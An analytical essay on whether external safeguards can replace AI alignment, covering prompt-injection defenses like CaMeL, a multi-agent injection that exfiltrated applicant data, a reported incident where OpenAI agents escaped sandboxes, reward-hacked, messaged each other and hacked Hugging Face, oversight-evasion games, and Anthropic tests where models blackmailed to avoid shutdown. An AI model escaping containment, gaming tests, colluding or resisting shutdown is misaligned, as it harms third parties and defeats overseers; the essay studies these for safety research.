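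Sacks's argument is incomplete because it ignores the attacks that limiting hosted models might prevent. A month earlier, the US government had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Both models returned on July 1 with additional limits. Anthropic also uses what it calls a safety margin, which blocks some borderline but harmless requests to catch more harmful ones. It widened this margin for Fable 5 compared with earlier models.

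Moving the threshold can't remove this conflict, because it trades one kind of error for the other. Vetting users, as OpenAI does for security defenders, would help both a filter and a model, but a team responding to an attack benefits only if the developer has already approved its account.

### What would settle the question

Anthropic's published tests don't isolate the effect of a gap in ability between the filter and the model, because the company changed the classifiers, the guarded model and the terms of the bounty between rounds. A better experiment would use the same filter to guard increasingly capable models, with equally skilled attackers asking the same questions.

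If attackers needed less time as the models improved, that would suggest that filters have to grow along with the models they guard. If the time stayed about the same, a small filter might keep protecting a much stronger model, at least on subjects with clear rules. Repeating the experiment with and without a probe would show how much of the protection depends on access to the model's internals.

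Theorem 1 would matter more in practice if researchers found an ordinarily trained model that acted on concealed instructions a well-trained filter couldn't learn to recognize. A proof that such instructions always leave traces that a probe can detect with little compute would make the theorem less of a concern.

To test a commercial filter on failures absent from its training data, outside testers would need to know what that data contained. Developers could also publish refusal rates for groups such as security teams and biologists, since an average over all traffic is a poor guide to the rate for either group.

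Studying the harms in Theorem 4 would require a different kind of evidence, because they appear only after someone acts on an answer. Researchers would have to record a filter's decisions on complex plans and compare them with what happened when people carried out the approved plans.

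## Whether limits on tools can bound harm

A filter has to recognize harm in text, and some harm appears only after someone acts on the text. A tool restriction blocks an action whatever the reason for it, so it doesn't need to recognize bad intent. An assistant without email access can't email a stolen document to anyone, but it also can't email the documents its user wants to share.

Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions that depend on the circumstances. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since 2024 toward defenses in which fixed rules outside the model decide whether each action goes ahead. A leading example is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025.

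### How CaMeL sends a document

Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the notes also decides what to do next, so a prompt injection in the notes could redirect it.

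CaMeL divides this work between two models. The planner sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, with these steps:

1. Find the notes from the last meeting.
2. Extract the document's name from the notes.
3. Extract Bob's address from the notes.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send the document to that address.

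A separate, quarantined model carries out steps 2 and 3. It reads the notes but has no tools, and it can only return a value for the program to use, such as an email address. The planner doesn't see that value, so nothing in the notes can make the planner add a sixth step.

An attacker could still corrupt a value. Text in the notes might lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and step 5 would then send the document to the attacker. Willison, who proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, acknowledges that his version had this flaw.

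CaMeL adds an interpreter that runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the action, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the action. Here the policy might allow the email only if the recipient already has permission to read the document, and otherwise ask the user. The attacker's address would fail this check, and so would Bob's if nobody had given him permission yet.

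The document's name also came from the notes. An attacker could change it to the name of another file that Bob is allowed to read, and this policy would let the assistant send him that file instead.

### What it stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines prompt injections with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, messaging service and travel agency. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on it, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system and Progent, which limits each agent's permissions, both completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against Progent.

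*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialized ones. Each model faced 949 attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
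| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly all of the benchmark's attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better training has made CaMeL unnecessary, because these attacks don't adapt to their target. In larger tests, attackers who did adapt had some success against every leading model.

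*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much adapting an attack can help it get past a defense. Its program rewrites an attack up to six times, and the only feedback it uses is whether each version worked. One filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks got past it. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses tested, because it tracks where text came from, and rewording an attack doesn't change that. It also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

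Much of this loss comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policy checks on and off. Turning them on blocked every attack but halved task completion, to 18 of 48 runs. The model's skill matters too. In the runs that *MetaPermit* (2026) reports, the model usually retrieved the information it needed and then stopped, so the attack failed, but the user's task was left unfinished.

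Comparing completed tasks may still be unfair to CaMeL. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that real products often make up for weak defenses by asking the user to approve each important action. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3%, and FIDES, a Microsoft system similar to CaMeL, completed 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%, because it tells the planner the policies so that the planner can avoid breaking them.

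Other later systems also reduce agents' usefulness less. The agent that Garby and colleagues built completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Ma and colleagues found that Progent and another system, ROPE, reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. Stronger models also lose less performance. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

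CaMeL does worst when an agent can't know the next step until it has seen the result of the last one. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result in which CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended work. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that does much better there. It cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, and it completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent when there was no attack (51.7% compared with 53.3%), but fewer under attack (37.1% compared with 55.5%).

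### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. For example, if the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a forged date could trigger the payment. CaMeL also guarantees that every action satisfies the written policy.

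Both parts depend on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labeling. In one, a program can reveal whether a bank balance is high by skipping a step. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a step that depends on the balance changes it. When the program skips that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals whether the balance is high. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that it prevents this kind of leak.

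The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent didn't obey the instruction, but it copied the summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outside address. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, after which none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded.

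All these protections defend the plan against text that the agent reads, but they don't protect the user from the model that writes the plan. Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL, FIDES and their own system all assume that the user, planner and tools are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for prompt injection, because the planner never sees the attacker's text, but not for misalignment, where the planner itself may be the source of the harm.

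Suppose the planner in Bob's example had a bad goal and wrote an outsider's address directly into the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of CaMeL that treats any value written by the planner as trusted. A rule that recipients must be trusted would therefore let this email through, even though the software enforced the rule correctly.

A policy can avoid relying on the planner. If an administrator keeps a list of people who may receive the document, a check against that list stops the email no matter who supplied the address. Garby and colleagues proved more generally that, in their language, even a fully compromised planner can do only what the label checks allow, provided every sensitive tool performs those checks itself.

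The proof has an exception for tasks that require the plan to mark untrusted data as trusted, such as paying a bill described in a file. A careless or malicious planner could do this freely unless the harness limits it. So only the checks on the tools, not separating the two models, can bound the harm from a misaligned planner. The planner can still do anything those checks permit.

### Harm within the rules

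Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, found that an agent could cause harm through permitted actions. They tested an agent inside a business application with a fixed set of actions. With some of their safeguards turned off, the agent twice changed the wrong record. The application's own security checks didn't stop it because the user had permission to change that record and the request was correctly formatted. The error could be caught only by asking the user which record they meant or asking for confirmation.

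As with the gym waitlist, an agent can choose a harmful way to do what its user asked. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells an agent to plan the day efficiently. The agent cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work. A rule against cancelling appointments would prevent this, but it would also make a calendar assistant much less useful.

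Users' requests often leave out what a policy would need to specify. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left for the agent to find elsewhere. Fixed attacks on an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user didn't name an action, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. When the user named the action, the attacks succeeded 43% to 64% of the time, depending on whether the request also included the details.

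In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, which gives the amount and the recipient. A policy that forbids payments to recipients named in files would block the real bill, and a policy that permits them would also let the agent pay a forged bill. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent were of this kind, and CaMeL's developers had already excluded this case from what their system was meant to stop. Garby and colleagues conclude that tracking where information came from can't solve the problem. To refuse only the forged bill, the agent would need a model or a person to judge that the file's contents looked suspicious.

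Nikolaou and colleagues try to make policies easier to write. In their system, a language model turns a user's words into formal rules, and software checks the whole plan against them before the agent acts. One rule might forbid the agent from disconnecting a computer from the network without approval from the team handling the incident. The software can confirm that a rule refers to real tools and that the plan obeys it, but not that the rule captures what the user meant. Willison worries about the alternative, which is having people write the rules themselves. He says that after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system.

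### Labels that spread and prompts that nobody reads

Even a well-written policy can become too strict as an agent works, because restrictions on what the agent reads carry over to what it writes. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, the people who may read a summary of both are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Each further source can shrink this group but never enlarge it.

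CaMeL delays the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. Engineers can also divide work among agents so that fewer of them handle restricted data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how such arrangements affect task completion and found a limit to what they can recover. Recovering more requires authorized exceptions to the rules.

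The user is often the one who authorizes an agent's actions. Willison warns that users who are constantly asked for approval may start saying yes to everything. He notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Asking less often should help. PRUDENTIA lets a user vouch for a whole to-do list once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed up to 2.9 times as many approvals as PRUDENTIA.

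Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that a person would stop every malicious action. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* assumed, when measuring usefulness, that the user would approve every disclosure. Neither study measured how real users respond. If users approve malicious requests as readily as ordinary ones, a system that relies on their approval is less secure than its test results suggest.

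### A refund agent and a general assistant

These gaps matter much less for an agent with few tools and a fixed task. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might be limited to 20 refunds a day, each for no more than $50 and only to the card that paid for the order. However badly the model behaves, the shop can lose at most 20 × $50 = $1,000 a day through refunds. In general, if an agent can take at most n actions and none can do more than h in harm, the total can't exceed n × h, provided the harms simply add up.

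This is substitution in the strong sense, because the cap on refunds doesn't depend on the model's goals. But a very capable agent might find a way around the software that enforces the cap. The cap also covers only refunds, so if the agent writes to customers as well, it wouldn't prevent the agent from misleading them.

Sohail and Haider's results suggest that narrow agents can be useful too. With all its safeguards on, their agent completed 23 of 25 test tasks and took no unsafe actions. With some safeguards off, it completed only 17, partly because it no longer received specific error messages that helped it correct its mistakes. But the test was small. If the tasks were independent, an agent that acted unsafely on 11% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of taking no unsafe actions in all 25.

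A general assistant with email, a browser and a payment account has no obvious value for h, because one permitted email could end a business deal or reveal a secret. The assistant also has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out, a combination Willison calls "the lethal trifecta".

The browser is especially hard to restrict because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by clicking. The planner has to prepare for many possible screens in advance, and an attacker can still manipulate what the screen shows. Additional checks had difficulty distinguishing fake cookie notices from real ones without interfering with ordinary work.

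| | Refund agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Few, and known in advance | Most things a person can do online |
| Who decides the policy | An engineer, once | Someone, again for each new request |
| Worst permitted action | A wrong refund of $50 | A message or payment with no clear limit on its harm |
| Need for approvals | Rare | Frequent, unless the policy is loose |
| Can restrictions replace alignment? | Yes for its actions, if the limits hold | No, though they can reduce the damage |

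Developers can move a product toward the left-hand column. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes work by 11 researchers on designing agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. For example, a company might have a separate agent with a spending limit handle payments. The assistant would still decide what to ask that agent to pay for, so the assistant's alignment would matter for spending up to the limit.

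### Tests with a hostile planner

Most of these experiments test attacks from outside, with a planner that is trying to help. In 2026, *Bounded Agents* instead inserted the attacker's action into the agent's run, as if the model had already been taken over, so that the surrounding software had to stop it. Researchers could use the same method to study misalignment. A red team that controlled the planner and knew the policy would look for the most harmful sequence of actions the policy permits. The result would be a worst-case loss, which is more useful than the share of attacks blocked for judging whether external safeguards can replace an aligned model.

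For the refund agent, the loss should match the calculated limit, and a larger loss would mean there was a mistake in the policy or the software. For a general assistant, the most important result would be how large the loss is when the assistant is useful enough for people to accept. If that loss stayed small across many kinds of work, restrictions could replace alignment far more widely than current evidence suggests. The people writing the policies shouldn't see the test tasks beforehand, because a policy written around known tasks can prevent harm without making the agent less useful on them.

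The tests would also need real users. Researchers could plant malicious requests among ordinary ones and count how many users approve them. The tests would have to run for weeks, since a user who reads the first approval prompt carefully may not read the hundredth.

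## Whether safeguards hold as models grow more capable

A cap on an agent's refunds works only as long as the software enforcing it works. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of the isolated computers where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorization. Some commentators concluded that no container can hold a capable model, while others concluded that OpenAI had built a poor container.

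### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had weakened the models' trained refusals of cybersecurity requests to measure their full abilities. The models ran as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Previously unknown flaws in that service gave them a way out of the sandboxes.

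Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI control, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had discovered how to message each other. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass on tasks they couldn't solve.

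The attack didn't help the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had an answer that would have passed. They kept going because they expected a check on how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. The company noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the breach the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate.

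### The habits OpenAI blamed

OpenAI identified four patterns of misaligned behavior. The first was reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. The agents also persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. One agent paused an attack because it was unauthorized, then continued after another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

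The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the discussion.

Training had encouraged some of this behavior. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. However, some agents read the messages and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

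### What the missing safeguards might have done

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* compares the test with the company's public products, which have several protections that the test lacked.

| Protection | During the test | What OpenAI reported afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Production harness and system prompt | Absent | Can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
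| Cybersecurity classifiers | Off | Would have flagged high-risk work on the test itself |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Absent | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning | Not running | Would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach |
| Sandbox and network limits | On | Agents combined unknown flaws to get past them |
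| Ordinary security monitoring | On | Raised alerts before the breach, but testing continued or soon resumed |

OpenAI couldn't have turned on every safeguard, because classifiers that block hacking would also block a test of hacking. But a monitor that only raises an alarm could have run without affecting the results.

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, a security tool detected unusual activity, and responders traced it to agents exchanging messages during an earlier run of the same test. The staff on duty decided not to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that an internal team had seen similar behavior in late May. A day's warning would probably have been enough to prevent the breach, but only if the staff had taken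 it more seriously than the earlier alarms.

The estimate of a day's warning also applies to the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident. A monitor designed before July might have done worse. The outside investigation doesn't settle this because it did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards (Greenblatt, 2026).

The 100-fold drop needs similar caution. The technical report calls the experiments preliminary, and OpenAI says the tendency "can" fall by that much, so the figure may describe a good case rather than a typical one. The risk also depends on the number of agents. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a 1% chance of compromising infrastructure, about 100 would do so. After a 100-fold drop, the expected number is one, and the chance that at least one agent does it is still 63%.

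In July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face and hundreds of agents exploited it within hours, so a single failure could be serious. But the agents encouraged each other, so if far fewer had misbehaved at the start, the group might never have formed, and the benefit could have been larger than calculated.

It is also unclear whether the drop counts as a success for external safeguards, since a system prompt doesn't stop a model that attempts harm despite its instructions. The result suggests that the models could behave much better when told to stay within bounds, and that their good behavior depended heavily on being told.

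### Bad container or bad model?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, blames the sandbox. She says in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one wasn't truly sealed, because the agents could reach a service for downloading software. Khlaaf has audited systems used in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that a similar connection in the sandbox was "entirely unnecessary".

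A Lawfare article raises a related objection to OpenAI's account, arguing that the company made a security failure sound like an advertisement by emphasizing how capable and determined its models were.

This reading fits the principle in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that any part of the protective software a model can reach must withstand deliberate attack by the model. OpenAI's package service did not withstand such an attack. Using a computer with no connection to that service would have closed this route, but it would also have made agents that need to install software harder to test.

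Others doubt that better engineering would be enough. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch each escape route but can't patch everything "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network supports stronger containment but thinks people should prepare for a world where even the best practices aren't good enough.

The case for blaming the model is that it shouldn't have attacked anyone, however weak the sandbox was. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a test program, not another company, and some agents joined the attack on the company after writing that it was outside their task. According to NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos thinks models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them not to.

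The choice of model seems to have mattered. An internal research model drove most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. The gap could reflect differences in training, but the published figures don't include how many agents ran on each model or how much time they had.

*More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* attributes the breach to misalignment, poor infrastructure and a "colossal failure of supervision", which is the most convincing account of the incident itself. The breach required agents that would attempt an attack, a route out of the sandbox, and a failure to stop them in time. Removing any one of these would probably have prevented it, but that doesn't show that any one protection would be enough next time.

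OpenAI's response covered all three. It began building more isolated sandboxes, with separate network controls inside and outside them. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

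The incident doesn't show which of the main interpretations is right, because OpenAI had weakened both kinds of protection. The models had reduced refusals, and the most relevant monitors were off. Evidence that good safeguards fail against a badly behaved model would require those safeguards to be in place, and evidence that a well-aligned model is safe in a weak sandbox would require a model without these habits or reduced refusals.

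Running the missing monitors on recorded activity can show that they would have raised an alarm, but not what the agents would have done after someone blocked them.

The incident does show how persistently agents can search for gaps just to pass a test. It also shows that agents can threaten the safeguards themselves. Axios reported that after breaching OpenAI's internal systems, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. If an agent that defeats one safeguard can then switch off a second, the two offer much less protection than they seem to.

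### When the overseer is weaker

OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning depends on models putting their plans into words. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study from November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to solve problems this way closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A monitor that would have worked in July may therefore give less warning with later models.

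In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the gap in ability between a model and its overseer affects the overseer's chance of success. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to catch or stop the first. They then related the results to each model's general ability.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the stronger player's rating is higher by d, the weaker player's expected chance of winning is

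1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about 9% of the time. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Each game also had its own ratings, because a model that is much better in general may be only slightly better at hiding a flaw in a program.

The researchers then estimated how often nested oversight would succeed. In this method, people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next, and every step has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

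| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a fictional scenario | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so the Debate result is less encouraging than it looks. The chances of success generally fell further as the capability gap widened.

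Greater ability didn't always favor the model trying to defeat oversight. In Debate, it helped judges but gave debaters almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than overseers, but only by making attackers better at writing hidden flaws that worked. Overseers still caught about the same share of those flaws. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from added ability than the model it oversees.

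The estimates in the table are a poor guide to the actual risk of losing control of an AI. Engels and colleagues told the models to play deceptive roles, and the escapes happened only in a story narrated by another model. Many of the hidden flaws were obvious to people. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like, and the games used models from 2025 or earlier. They also tested only single rounds of oversight and calculated the nested results from those. Above all, the overseers worked without most of the safeguards a developer would add, such as limits on tools. The study provides stronger evidence that the type of oversight matters than that oversight will fail at any particular capability gap.

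### Can anyone prove that containment is impossible?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes the stronger claim that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The argument received wide press attention after a journal published it in 2021. It relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input.

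Suppose that someone had a program, Harm(R, D), that could always tell whether running any program R on any input D would harm people. They could then take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something harmful.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence able to run any program. They define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm, that can decide whether any given program would harm people. Suppose Harm exists, and consider a program that first runs another program, T, and then harms people. If T only performs a calculation, the combined program harms people if and only if T finishes. Harm could therefore be used to determine whether T finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

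Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Anyone who could certify the program as safe would have proved the conjecture.

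The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it doesn't show that safeguards fail as models become more capable. Ordinary computers can already run any program, so the same limit applies to them. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without proof that an app won't start a war, but they say this confidence may not extend to a superintelligence. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

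The theorem also does not favor alignment over containment, because if undecidability ruled out relying on safeguards, it would rule out relying on alignment too. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to show that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that within any sufficiently powerful formal system, some AIs could be safe but not provably so.

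The most important limitation is that containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, allows no errors of either kind. It has to stop every harmful program and permit every harmless one. A real gatekeeper can refuse whatever it can't check. Pérez-Acle describes this with three sets of programs: O, those the gatekeeper has to accept; A, those it does accept; and P, those that are actually safe. It does its job if

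O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gatekeeper accepts every program it must and no dangerous ones, but it may reject some safe programs. This can work even when nobody could list all of P. For example, a gatekeeper might accept only programs of a simple, recognizable form that contain no instruction for the forbidden action.

This safety reduces usefulness. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny model programs, a simple rule of this kind never accepted an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it accepted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the programs grew from three internal states to five. More sophisticated rules could accept more of the safe programs.

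A gatekeeper can also set a time limit, which makes every program checkable in principle. However, Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. Blocking a forbidden action as it happens requires no prediction. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to work this way, and it failed because of software flaws, not the halting problem.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI from parts that people have already verified. They also suggest a judge that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. This works only if the model always stops and produces an output to check, so they would limit how long an agent can run. The design guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining a judge that captures what people want.

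Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted designs but rejected them, arguing that formal checking works only for narrow programs, such as those that schedule trains, while people will want a superintelligence to help with epidemics and climate change. This serious objection shows that a safe design might be too limited for some purposes, but it does not show that a safe design is impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made a similar distinction in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), writing that the theorem does not preclude practical safety work.

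Pérez-Acle's experiments also suggest that the limit would matter in practice if a capable model tried to write programs that defeat the checker. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe program whose status Pérez-Acle could determine. But each checker that took a shortcut failed on a program written specifically to defeat it. Such programs are unlikely to arise by accident, so a gatekeeper can rely on quicker checks when the model has no reason to write them.

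### Varying the model and the safeguards separately

A better test would repeat the July evaluation on copies of the relevant systems that have no connection to real companies. Researchers would compare two equally skilled versions of a model, one trained to stop when a task is impossible and one with the habits OpenAI found. They would test each version with full and reduced safeguards, then repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

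To test whether safeguards hold as models grow more capable, researchers would need to record how often each version of a model attempted something harmful, what share of the attempts the safeguards stopped, and how much warning people had. Developers would need to finalize the monitors before the test, and outside researchers would need to check the results. The people on duty should also handle alarms as they normally would, since OpenAI's staff had let an earlier run continue after an alert.

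If the safeguards stopped a smaller share of attempts with each model generation, even when defenders used equally strong AI to find flaws, that would support the claim that containment fails as models improve. If the share stayed about the same, the July incident would look more like the result of poor engineering. If the better-trained version rarely attempted harm even with reduced safeguards, that would suggest that alignment could have prevented the breach without a better sandbox.

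## How far alignment training generalizes

Better training might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but no developer can train a model on every situation it will meet. Alignment therefore depends on how well training generalizes to new situations. The evidence is mixed even for models used as released, without anyone deliberately removing their refusals. Some alignment training generalizes surprisingly well, while some does little to improve behavior outside the test it imitates.

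### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company tried to train this behavior out of Claude. They mainly blame the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

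The researchers compared training sets using three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to cause harm by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as being open and respecting human decisions, and deleted those instructions before training. In these examples, the assistant still resisted the temptation but tended to discuss its ethical reasons.

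In the most efficient training set, the user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma. The user asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution.

| Training added to Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and discussing the ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
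| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

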